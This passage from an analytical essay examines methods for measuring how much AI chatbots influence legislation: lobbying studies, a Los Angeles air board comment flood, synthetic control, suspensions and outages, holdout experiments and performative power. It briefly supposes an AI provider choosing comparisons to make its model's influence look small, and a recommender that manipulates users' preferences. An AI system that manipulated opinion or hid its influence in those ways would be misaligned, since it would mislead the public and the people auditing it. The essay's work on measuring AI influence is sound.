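If the conversations took place just before the vote, the estimator would use 12.9 points of opinion change instead of 1.9, and the rise would be about 1.2 points. The margin of error in the ten-month figure alone means the first answer could range from about 0.04 to 0.3 points, and the three invented figures could easily add more uncertainty than that.

### What research on lobbying adds

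Studies of lobbying offer a check on such results because they relate effort to enactment without going through the links in between. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, examined 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which it enacted 45. Kang treated each part of a bill that deals with one issue as a separate policy, and so could follow an extension of a solar tax credit from an energy bill that failed into the financial bailout bill that became law.

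Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 percentage points on average. An unopposed group would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Supporters and opponents cancelled out about 20 per cent of each other's direct effects. Lobbying could still pay, because the average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so a 1.2-point change in its chance of enactment was worth over $6 million.

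The estimate depends on a model of how the groups behave. Disclosure reports give a group's total spending but not what it spent on each policy, so Kang assumed that groups spend on a policy until another dollar would bring in no more than it costs. The estimate also starts from policies that someone had already introduced. In a summary for an LSE blog, Kang notes that lobbyists might keep some policies off the agenda, and leaves their effect on the content of bills to future research. A chatbot that gives a legislator the idea for a bill, as happened to Priestley in Vermont, would influence the agenda and the content of bills, which the estimate leaves out.

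An effect that is tiny on average can still be large for one bill. According to emLab, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. The two results are compatible because most policies have so little chance of passing that opponents can hardly reduce it, while a few have a real chance that can move either way. An estimator who concludes that chatbots raised the average bill's chance by several points should therefore suspect a mistake in the chain of estimates, though the same figure would be believable for one closely fought bill.

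### The Southern California air board

A decision on gas appliances shows how hard it is to apply the chain to a real vote. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. On 6 June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 to reject two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters, which were regulations rather than statutes. The rules would have set sales targets for zero-emission models of 30 per cent in 2027, rising to 90 per cent by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On 7-5 vote, AQMD rejects gas appliance surcharge* (2025).

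More than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, which describes itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Public records and the district's staff confirm this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to get the messages. The total number of comments is less certain. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 14,000 on the day of the vote, while Newsday reported more than 30,000.

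It is disputed whether AI wrote any of the comments. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints an early version of the newspaper's story, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, despite the headline. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the Los Angeles Times that AI did not write the letters. He said the product uses AI in several places, for instance to help clients describe their campaigns, and that other clients use AI to write messages. He declined to explain how the company produced the 20,000 comments, citing confidentiality agreements. In *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, a Sierra Club adviser who wants an official investigation told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial.

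It is also unclear how many of the comments were genuine. Takemura reports that the district wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that people might have forgotten. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) correctly describes the three as a majority of respondents, but even if the five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. There are other suspicious signs, such as several messages from one CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people.

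If one of the seven opponents had voted yes, the result would have been a 6–6 tie, which would normally leave a proposal unadopted. If two had, the rules would have passed 7 to 5. One changed vote would also have been enough if the board's thirteenth voting member, who didn't vote, had voted yes. The question is therefore whether the comments turned at least two of the seven against the rules.

Suppose that the comments had the same chance of turning each of the seven against, independently of the others, and turned nobody in favour. If that chance was 10 per cent, there is a 15 per cent probability that the comments decided the vote. For the comments to be as likely as not to have decided it, the chance would have to be about 23 per cent, or 50 per cent if the seven all responded together.

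No available evidence establishes how large that chance is. Unnamed agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and pointed out that an agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten comments. That is good evidence that the board faced unusual pressure, but not that the pressure changed two votes. Klink claimed in a sponsored article that the emails "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but he makes his living from such campaigns. The opinion article infers from the board's later rejection of the rules that the flood of emails "seemingly worked".

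The board had many other reasons to reject the rules. The gas company and its allies had campaigned against them for months, and Klink says almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed them. Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, urged the board to reject them two days before the vote, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. Bill Essayli, the US attorney in Los Angeles, threatened to sue if the board passed them. A federal court had also struck down a gas ban in Berkeley in 2023. Several of these reasons may have been enough to persuade some members even if no emails had been sent.

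Board members' explanations mostly concern cost. Janet Nguyen said the rules would punish ordinary residents, and Victor Manuel Perez cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in Riverside County's *Supervisor V. Manuel Perez Stands with Local Policymakers in the Coachella Valley* (2025). Carlos Rodriguez came closest to mentioning the campaign when he said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town" over the rules, as reported in Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025). He could equally have meant the emails, people he had met, or the local officials who spoke against the rules.

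Ten days after the vote, Orange County issued a press release on behalf of directors on the board, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025). It says that more than 250 people spoke out against the rules and defeated them. This seems to overstate the opposition, since newspaper accounts put the whole turnout at about 250, including many supporters of the rules. If the press release is right about why the rules failed, the speakers mattered more than the emails, but politicians have an obvious reason to credit people who came in person.

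Sworn testimony could establish more than these statements do. Members could say whether they read the comments, whether staff told them the total, and whether they took it as a measure of public opinion. The most useful evidence would be dated records of what members said before the emails arrived. If six of the seven had already told colleagues they would vote no, and never wavered, then the emails changed at most one vote and did not decide the result on their own. Testimony could not show as firmly that the emails did decide the result. A member who sincerely believes that cost decided the matter may not know how much a full inbox made the cost seem important, and a member who now regrets the vote has a reason to blame fake emails.

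Even if the comments were proven to have changed two votes, the AI's influence would depend on whether the baseline is no campaign at all or the same campaign without AI. Klink could have collected form letters with ordinary software. If Clevinger is telling the truth, nearly all of the 20,000 comments might have been submitted without AI. The effect on policy is also smaller than the 7–5 vote suggests. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, so the campaign may have delayed or weakened the rules without ending them.

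## Comparing places with and without the AI

The air board voted once, after receiving the comments, and nobody can rerun the vote without them. But many legislatures consider similar bills, and some use AI much more than others. An estimator can therefore compare the laws of places with different exposure to AI, without tracing the links between a conversation and a vote.

The main weakness of this approach is that AI systems are available almost everywhere, so the places that stand in for a world without AI usually have it too. Any effect that AI had in both places cancels out, which makes the estimate too small. If AI changed the law by the same amount everywhere, the estimate will be close to zero however large the change was.

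### How synthetic control works

No state has an exact counterpart, because its neighbours differ in population, politics and much else. A researcher who picks one by judgement may pick the one that gives a convenient answer. Synthetic control instead uses a weighted average of several places, with weights set by a calculation. The standard example is *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010), which studied California's tobacco programme.

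In November 1988 California passed Proposition 99, which added 25 cents to the tax on a pack of cigarettes and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales fell after it took effect in January 1989, but they were already falling. The rest of the country was a poor guide to what would have happened without the law, since sales per person there were about 27 per cent higher in 1988 and had been falling more slowly.

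The researchers first chose an outcome, the number of packs sold per person each year, and then the donor pool. A donor has to show what happens without a large tobacco programme, so they left out four states that started their own, seven that raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. That left 38 states. The matching period ran from 1970, when the data begin, to 1988.

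A computer then searched for the weights that made the average of the donors most like California before the programme. It compared the two on cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988, the price of cigarettes, income, the share of young people and beer consumption. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one. The best match was about 33 per cent Utah, 23 per cent Nevada, 20 per cent Montana, 16 per cent Colorado and 7 per cent Connecticut. The other 33 states got no weight.

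The estimated effect in year t is the gap

Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + wₙYₙₜ)

where Y₁ₜ is California's outcome in that year, Y₂ₜ to Yₙₜ are the donors' outcomes, and w₂ to wₙ are the donors' weights. In 1988 sales were 90.1 packs per person in California and 91.6 in its synthetic version, while the average for the 38 donors was 114.2. By 2000 California was about 26 packs below its synthetic version.

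Because the list of donors is short, anyone disputing the estimate can see which states it relies on and object to an unsuitable one. Abadie (2021) adds that researchers can publish the weights before they know the outcome. An AI provider that did this could not later swap donors to make its influence look small.

A gap can also open by chance. To judge how likely that is, Abadie and colleagues ran placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each donor as if it had started a programme in 1988. Some of these tests were useless because no average of other states could match the donor. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales in the pool every year before the programme. They therefore compared California with the 19 donors they could match almost as well, and California's gap was the largest. If the programme had done nothing and each of the 20 states was equally likely to have the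 largest gap, California's chance of having it was 1/20, or 5 per cent. In another version, they divided each state's prediction error after 1988 by its error before, which let them use all 38 donors. California again came first, and the equivalent chance was 1/39, or 2.6 per cent.

### An example with laws

Suppose a state's legislature starts using AI heavily before its third session. The estimator counts the provisions in each session that loosen the rules on automated systems, and uses two other states as donors. The numbers are invented.

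| Provisions enacted | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 (after AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Donor A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Donor B | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Half of A plus half of B | 4 | 6 | 7 |

With weights of one half, the synthetic state matches the real state's record exactly in the first two sessions. In the third, the synthetic state has 7 provisions and the real one has 10, so the estimated effect is 3 provisions.

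The example is too small for a placebo test. In each of the first two sessions, donor A enacted the fewest provisions and donor B enacted the most, so no average of the other states matches either of them. With 19 well-matched donors, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) would be 1/20, and the state with the AI would reach it only if its gap were the largest of the 20.

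Now suppose that people in the donor states also discussed these laws with chatbots, and that AI raised each donor's count by 2. Without AI, A would have enacted 3 provisions and B would have enacted 7. Their average is 5, so the true effect on the state is 10 − 5, or 5. The observed counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 3.

### When every place is exposed

In general, if the weights would have predicted the state's laws correctly in a world without AI,

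estimated effect = true effect in the state − weighted average of the true effects in the donors

Because the weights add up to one, an effect that is the same everywhere cancels out of the estimate. If AI had added 5 provisions in all three states, donor A would have enacted 8 and donor B 12. Their average would be 10, the same as the state's count, so the estimate would be zero. It would also be zero if AI had added 50 provisions in each state.

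This comparison should show no effect whether AI has no influence on legislation or influences every legislature equally, so a provider could not use that result to show that its model had not affected the law. If the comparison states were more exposed to AI than the state being studied, or responded more strongly, the estimate could have the wrong sign.

Abadie and colleagues recognised this danger in their study. Proposition 99 might have spread anti-smoking feeling to other states, or led tobacco companies to move advertising money from those states to California. Either would have reduced smoking in the donor states and made the programme's effect look smaller. They judged the problem minor, which was reasonable for a programme that began in one state. But an AI provider usually releases a model in most of the world on the same day, so any slant in the model's advice reaches all those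 places at once.

Spillover can also push an estimate up. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, reanalysed the California data and got smaller effects for each of the first four years. They suggest that spillover into Nevada, which made up almost a quarter of synthetic California, made the original estimates too large. When smokers cross the border to avoid a tax, sales rise on the other side, which widens the gap between the state and its synthetic version. Something similar could happen with legislation if lobbyists with AI tools moved their effort from the donor states to the state in question. But a model that gives similar advice everywhere will mostly push the donors in the same direction as the state, which biases the estimate towards zero.

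Cao and Dowd also warn that the method may select the most contaminated donors. It gives weight to places whose past resembles the state's, and spillover may travel through the same connections that made them alike. For example, two states that share industries and lobbyists will have similar legislative records. If a lobbyist in one state gets an idea from a chatbot, the idea is likely to appear next in the other state.

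With partly exposed donors, the method still estimates the effect of the studied state's extra exposure. That might be enough for a legislature deciding whether to reduce its AI use to its neighbours' level. It does not answer the question about a law-following AI, because the baseline for that question is silence by all AI systems.

### Correcting for exposed donors

Researchers often correct for spillover by leaving out a region's neighbours, and *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025) gives an example. This works if spillover stops at some distance, but a chatbot is as easy to reach from the other side of the country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the places where ChatGPT was not accessible. An average of those countries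 would be a poor comparison for Vermont, and some of them have their own chatbots.

When it is unclear which donors are contaminated, an estimator could use a test from *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024). The test uses data from before the intervention to predict each donor's outcome afterwards, and excludes donors that depart from the prediction. If AI had changed the law everywhere, every donor might fail, leaving the estimator with none to average. A donor could also fail for another reason, such as an election.

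A more promising approach is to use differences in how much places are exposed to the AI. Suppose that half of the legislative offices in the invented state use chatbots, compared with a fifth in each donor. The estimated effect of 3 provisions then corresponds to a difference in use of 30 percentage points, or one provision for every 10 points. If the effect is proportional to use, the state's 50 points of use produced 5 provisions, which is the true effect in the example.

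Proportionality is a strong assumption, because the data include no place without AI use. The first few offices to use AI might have the most effect, since one office is enough to introduce a bill. AI might then have added 4 provisions in each donor, where a fifth of offices used it, and 7 in the state. The observed difference would still be 3, but the proportional calculation would miss 2 of the 7 provisions. The calculation also requires figures on AI use in each legislature, which providers do not publish, and it leaves out lobbyists and voters unless their use can be counted too.

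Spillover models estimate the effects on the state and on the donors together. Cao and Dowd write a set of equations in which each place's outcome depends on the others', estimate them from the earlier data, and work out which effects best explain the later data. The researcher has to supply the pattern of spillover. One way is to list the donors it might have reached, but then at least one donor must be untouched. The model can sometimes handle spillover to every donor, but only if the researcher assumes more about the pattern, such as how fast the effect fades with distance. Cao and Dowd show that the equations have no unique solution if the spillover affects every donor equally, which may be roughly the situation with AI.

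Other versions have a similar limit. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps affected places in the donor pool and corrects for the effects on them, but its set-up includes at least one unaffected place. *Synthetic Controls with spillover effects* (2024) proposes replacing each affected donor with a synthetic version of itself before the main calculation, but replacements built from other affected places will be contaminated too.

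The last option is to report a range. Under the formula above, the true effect is the estimate plus the average effect on the donors. If the estimator assumes that AI added between 0 and 4 provisions in each donor, the true effect in the example lies between 3 and 7. The lower end assumes that AI did not, on average, reduce the number of these provisions in the donors. Abadie recommends this kind of reasoning when researchers know the likely direction of the spillover. The upper end depends on what the estimator thinks is plausible. Without a cap, AI might have been responsible for all the provisions in the donor states, and the effect could be as high as 10.

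When no place is free of AI, a range is the best of these options, though it is less satisfying than a single number. It doesn't require a donor place without AI, and readers who disagree with the cap can substitute their own.

### Copying, small numbers and politics

Legislatures that had no contact with AI would still copy those that did. After early reports that California's tobacco control programme worked, Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon adopted similar policies between 1993 and 1996, and Abadie and colleagues ended their study in 2000 partly because so many states had acted by then. Similarly, if AI had helped to shape a Californian privacy law and Vermont modelled its own on it, Vermont would no longer show what happens without AI. Copying takes time, so the comparison is least contaminated in the first legislative session after exposure to AI, but that is also when the smallest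 part of AI's influence has become law.

Legislatures also enact few relevant laws. Abadie warns that a small effect is hard to distinguish from other shocks to a single place, especially when the outcome varies a lot. In the invented example, suppose the AI has no effect and each state's count varies at random around its average (7 for the state, 5 for donor A and 9 for donor B), as the number of calls to a small office might. The state's count would still differ from the synthetic count by 3 or more in over a third of sessions.

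More data would help, but it accumulates slowly. California had 19 annual figures before the programme and 12 after it. A legislature with two-year sessions would need 38 years to produce as many earlier figures, and its politics may change so much in that time that the early sessions no longer help predict later ones. Such a legislature has completed one full session since ChatGPT's release, 2023–24. With only two earlier sessions, as in the example, a perfect match may be a coincidence. The estimator could instead count bills or amendments, which are much more numerous, but most of them never become law.

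The legislatures that take up AI early may also differ in their politics. Matching on past laws accounts for lasting differences, such as a state's long-standing dislike of regulation, but not for an election that brings in a majority that wants looser rules on AI and is keen to use it. The estimate of AI's influence would then include the effects of the election. One check is to pretend that exposure began earlier than it did. Abadie describes this check for German reunification, using a synthetic West Germany made from Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. When the calculation used 1980 as the date of reunification, the gap in income still opened around 1990, when reunification took place. If the gap between two legislatures opens before either used AI, something else caused it. But the check would not catch an election that coincided with the arrival of AI.

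Finally, statutes vary far more than packs of cigarettes do, so a count treats an exemption for one small industry as equal to the repeal of a whole act. Averages are also hard to interpret. If one donor requires companies to report all AI incidents and the other requires no reports, their average is half a duty, which neither legislature considered. Abadie advises choosing donors that each resemble the place under study, rather than donors whose large differences cancel out in the average. But he notes that the most similar places are often the ones that spillover reaches. For an act of Congress, the donors would have to be foreign parliaments, which work within different legal systems.

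### Suspensions, bans and outages

An estimator would get a better estimate from a place that suddenly lost access to AI for reasons unrelated to its laws. Events like this have happened, though on a small scale.

| Event | Dates | Who lost access | What they could still use | Time for a law to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT users in Italy | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a VPN | Four weeks, enough for an amendment to a pending bill |
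| The US House's ban on Copilot | March 2024 to 2025 | House staff, on House devices | The paid version of ChatGPT, and their own phones | More than a year |
| A ChatGPT outage | 10 June 2025, for over ten hours | Many users worldwide | Rival chatbots | Only a vote or deadline that day |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | All its users worldwide | Anthropic's other models, and rivals | 19 days, enough for a vote on a pending bill |

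In each case people lost one product and kept others. A comparison would therefore show what that product adds beyond its substitutes, which may be very little even if AI as a whole has a large influence. Part of the effect of earlier conversations on opinion can also last more than a month into a suspension.

Italy is the best documented case. Its data protection authority found that OpenAI was illegally collecting and processing personal data, and ChatGPT became inaccessible there the next day, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). On 12 April, the authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to comply, according to its *ChatGPT* (2023). From then on, users had reason to think the service might soon return and could put off work that needed it. An OpenAI spokesman announced its return on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

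Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output with the change in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. Less experienced Italians became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. Experienced users showed no overall change, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead reported that Italian users became less likely to release software in the first two working days and then recovered.

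*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that the productivity of Italian software developers fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the ban. The studies use different measures and samples, so they do not strictly contradict one another. If researchers can find either a rise or a fall for software, even though the site records every action, a few weeks of legislation is unlikely to give a clear answer.

Evasion of the ban makes the effect look smaller. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians soon turned to VPNs, which hide a user's location, and *Beyond Code* explains that the measured effect is then an average over people who lost ChatGPT and people who did not. If a third of those who would have been affected had kept using it, an average fall of 8.7 per cent would mean a fall of about 13 per cent among the rest. This is the same bias towards zero as before, but here the contamination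 is in the group that was supposed to go without ChatGPT.

The study closest to policy work concerns financial analysts, who also read documents, form judgements and write. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used AI-text detectors and found that analysts in Italy used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is strong because both groups were reacting to the same news about the same companies. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper from the same project, adds that the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, particularly for companies that few analysts followed.

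None of these studies covered legislation, and an equivalent comparison is hard to find there. Italian members of the European Parliament could be compared with members from other countries, who amend the same bills, but they do much of that work in Brussels, where ChatGPT was still available. The Italian parliament had some opportunity to change the law during the ban, because government decrees in Italy lapse unless parliament converts them into law within 60 days, and members can amend them in the process. An estimator could check whether those amendments changed during April 2023. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and if few members relied on it by then, its absence would have made little difference.

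A legislature's limits on its own use of AI can last long enough to affect statutes, but they block only one route by which AI can influence them. While the US House barred staff from using Copilot, lobbyists and constituents could still use any AI tool they liked. Staff may not have complied either, since most of the staffers the Post interviewed in 2026 did not know the House's rules on AI. The Senate cannot serve as a comparison for the House, because both chambers must pass the same statutes. State legislatures, whose rules on AI differ, make a better comparison. However, leaders who distrust AI may both restrict it in their own offices and support stricter laws on it.

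The timing of outages has nothing to do with politics, and there have been many of them, so an estimator could average over dozens to reduce the noise. An outage during office hours in Europe, when it is night in California, also allows a comparison between the two places. But an aide who can't reach a chatbot at noon can use another one or wait until the evening, so outages mostly measure the value of an immediate answer. An immediate answer might decide an amendment on the last night of a session, but it would rarely affect other legislation.

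The suspension of Claude Fable 5 left no place with access to compare with places without it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, wherever they were, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. If it had been able to cut off only foreign nationals, Americans would have kept a model that people in other countries had lost, and an estimator could have compared the two groups.

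Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, too short for many legislative offices to depend on it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. If losing Fable 5 changed no laws, that would show at most that legislators could manage without a new model when they still had an older one from the same company.

The suspension might still help answer the narrower question of how replaceable Fable 5 was for the few people who had started to rely on it. Anthropic required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, so records from the days before the suspension should still have existed when it ended. The company could in principle have checked whether people who had used the model for legislative work switched to Opus 4.8, and whether they got the same suggestions. Learning what happens to people who have used a model for months would require the provider to deliberately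 withhold it from a randomly chosen group.

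## Withholding or varying the AI at random

A provider, unlike an outside observer, can choose at random who gets its model. It could withhold the model from some legislative offices, or switch off only one behaviour there, such as volunteering policy arguments. These offices, called a holdout, would differ from the rest in politics, staff or enthusiasm for AI only by chance. This removes the main weakness of comparing legislatures that chose their own rules on AI.

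Switching off one behaviour is more practical than withholding the whole chatbot. An aide will open another chatbot if the first stops working, but may not notice if it answers the question and adds nothing. The provider can also act on the result directly by keeping or removing the behaviour.

### Offices, districts or weeks

The provider has to decide what to randomise, and the choice determines which spillovers it controls.

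| Unit of randomisation | Spillover it controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single accounts | None | An aide with the model passes its ideas to one without |
| Whole offices | Between colleagues in an office | Members of the same chamber persuade each other |
| All voters in a district | Between neighbours | Campaigns and news cross district lines |
| Whole legislatures | Between their members | Legislatures copy each other, and there are few of them |
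| Weeks, for everyone at once | Between people and places in the same week | Effects last into the following weeks |

Spillover between legislators is plausible but hard to measure. In a field experiment in New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson gave some state legislators data on opinion in their districts about a bill, then examined the roll-call vote. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large once it included legislators who got the information indirectly. In *Information Spillovers* (2017), he withdrew that conclusion because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally close in ideology. The corrected 95 per cent interval for the indirect effect runs from −0.325 to 0.200, where 1 would be a whole vote, so the experiment was too small to show whether spillover occurred. In *Considering Network Effects in the Design and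 Analysis of Field Experiments* (2021), Phadke and Desmarais found mixed evidence of spillover in two such experiments. Their methods require the researcher to specify in advance who influences whom.

Randomising by week, which statisticians call a switchback design, avoids that problem because in any given week either everyone has the AI or nobody does. Its weakness is that effects can carry over from one week to the next. For example, if a week with the AI adds 10 amendments that week and 4 the week after, leaving the AI on permanently adds 14 a week. If the provider instead tosses a coin each week, the weeks with the AI average 12 extra amendments (10 of their own, plus 4 half the time) and the weeks without it average 2, so the measured effect is 10 instead of 14.

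One remedy is a burn-in period. The provider switches in two-week blocks and ignores the first week of each, so the remaining week always follows a week of the same kind. The answer is then 14, but half the data is discarded. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyzed how carryover affects error in systems where the influence of past conditions gradually fades. With a standard switchback, halving the error takes about eight times as many periods, compared with four times without carryover. Well-chosen burn-in periods reduce this to close to four.

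Legislation needs a long burn-in after each switch because the AI's earlier influence can persist. In the persuasion experiments, over a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. If the provider discards the first three months of data after each switch and measures for the next three, a two-year session gives it four periods. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that precision depends on the number of assignments, so four is very few. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists conditions in which the design may be unsuitable, including large carryover, complex interactions across users or regions, and rapid change in the system. A legislature near the end of its session probably meets all three.

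A provider can also randomise across both people and time periods. Such designs can detect spillover, and *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) builds on them. They suit daily outcomes, such as the wording of draft amendments, much better than enacted laws.

### Performative power

Economists and computer scientists have a measure of what such an experiment would find. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, wanted to describe the power of digital platforms without first having to define a market. They define a company's performative power as the most it could change its users' behaviour, on average, by changing its algorithm:

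P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is what user u does now, z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the company took action f, and dist measures how far apart the two are. The sum runs over all n users, E is an average over chance, and the maximum is over every action the company could take. For an AI provider, the users could be legislators, z their positions on a bill, and f the use of a model version that produces arguments for a narrower reporting duty. Nobody can test every possible f, but the measured effect of any one f is a lower limit on P.

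Performative power differs from influence on the law because it counts movement in either direction. A chatbot that won three members over to a bill and turned three others against it would have considerable performative power without changing the tally. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review, explains that the measure can cover either what a platform could cause or what its past conduct did cause. A holdout run today measures the first, so it can't recover the effect of last year's model on last year's statute.

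*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured performative power in online search. The background was the European Commission's 2017 decision to fine Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The researchers built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, usually in about 40 milliseconds. For each Google search, the extension chose at random between the original page and six altered ones. Over five months with 85 participants, it recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

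When the extension swapped the top two Google results, the share of clicks going to the original top result fell from 43 to 24 per cent. It lost more than half of its clicks when moved to third place. On searches that brought up a shopping box, a one-place demotion combined with ads and boxes reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

The researchers did all this without Google's help, and an outsider could write a similar extension that hides a chatbot's unrequested policy arguments from users. But it would reach only people who installed it, and it would not work in a phone app. The search study recruited its participants through personal contact, and a legislature's staff would be harder to recruit.

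Legislation also has no outcome as quick and plentiful as the clicks in the search experiment, which came within moments of a search and numbered in the tens of thousands. The analysis assumes that rearranging one page does not affect what the user does on later searches, so the researchers kept the changes small enough that test users did not seem to notice them. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's own investigation had to stop after a week because it made the results noticeably worse. An assumption that one change has no later effect may not hold for legislation, because an aide who reads a good argument for an exemption on Monday may still be using it in June.

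### Estimating what people would have wanted

If a provider can't run an experiment, it might try to calculate the AI's influence from its logs. The nearest technical precedent is work on recommender systems, the software that picks videos or posts for users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked how users' preferences would have developed without the recommender, so that a company could check whether its recommender was pushing them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

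Their method starts from a log of the lists that users saw and the items they chose. The researchers train a neural network to infer each user's preferences as they change, and check the inferences by how well they predict the user's next choice. They then simulate the same users with a recommender that picks items at random. They call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts" and use them to approximate having no recommender. The real recommender's estimated influence is the difference between the preferences it produces and those in the random simulation.

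Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. The data were 10,000 histories of ten choices each. A recommender's score was the sum of users' engagement under their current preferences and how well the chosen items suited their original and natural preferences. One recommender, trained to maximise long-term engagement, had a true score of 3.36, but the method estimated 7.17. Another, trained to avoid unwanted shifts, had a true score of 15.52, and the method estimated 15.15. The method ranked the two correctly but gave the manipulative one about twice its true score. A provider could perhaps use such a method to choose between two versions of a model, but not to report how far either had changed anyone's mind.

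The method suits legislatures poorly. It assumes a known rule for how preferences determine choices. Users of a video site mostly click on what they like, but a legislator may vote for a bill she dislikes because the leadership asked her to. The method also needs many choices from each person, and a member usually votes on a bill only once or twice. It works best when the log covers many different recommenders, but a provider may have run only a few versions of its model during a session. Random picks are also a poor guide to what would happen without the AI, since a chatbot that gave random legal advice would be nothing like one that stayed silent.

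### Too few legislatures

Even a perfect lottery needs enough bills. Suppose that legislatures enact 20 per cent of some class of bills without the AI and 25 per cent with it. The provider wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the experiment's power), and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it is not. The number of independent bills it needs in each group is about

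n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two enactment rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates. With 0.20 and 0.25, this is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 bills per group.

The United States has 99 state legislative chambers. If the experiment used one bill in each and split the bills into two groups, it could reliably detect a rise from 20 per cent only if the rate reached about 45 per cent.

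Each chamber considers many bills, but those bills are not independent, because the same majority decides them all. The correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is 0 if bills in the same chamber are no more alike in their fate than bills in different chambers, and 1 if all the bills in a chamber pass or fail together. N bills, with m in each chamber, are equivalent to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If each chamber considers 50 relevant bills and ρ is 0.05, the 4,950 bills are equivalent to about 1,430, or a little over 700 per group. More bills would not be enough, because with ρ at 0.05 a chamber's bills are never equivalent to more than 20 independent ones, so 99 chambers can supply at most 990 per group. The actual number is lower still, because in every state except Nebraska a bill has to pass two chambers.

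Local governments are far more numerous, and Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two policy experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They reached the officials at 15 conventions between 2016 and 2018, according to J-PAL's *Measuring the impact of information on mayors' policy decisions*. In one experiment, they told mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, which are simple and effective. The summary of the 2020 working paper reports that this made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. A provider could copy the design by letting its model mention such a finding to some municipalities and not others. This would provide good evidence of the model's influence on cheap administrative measures, but weaker evidence of its influence on a contested statute.

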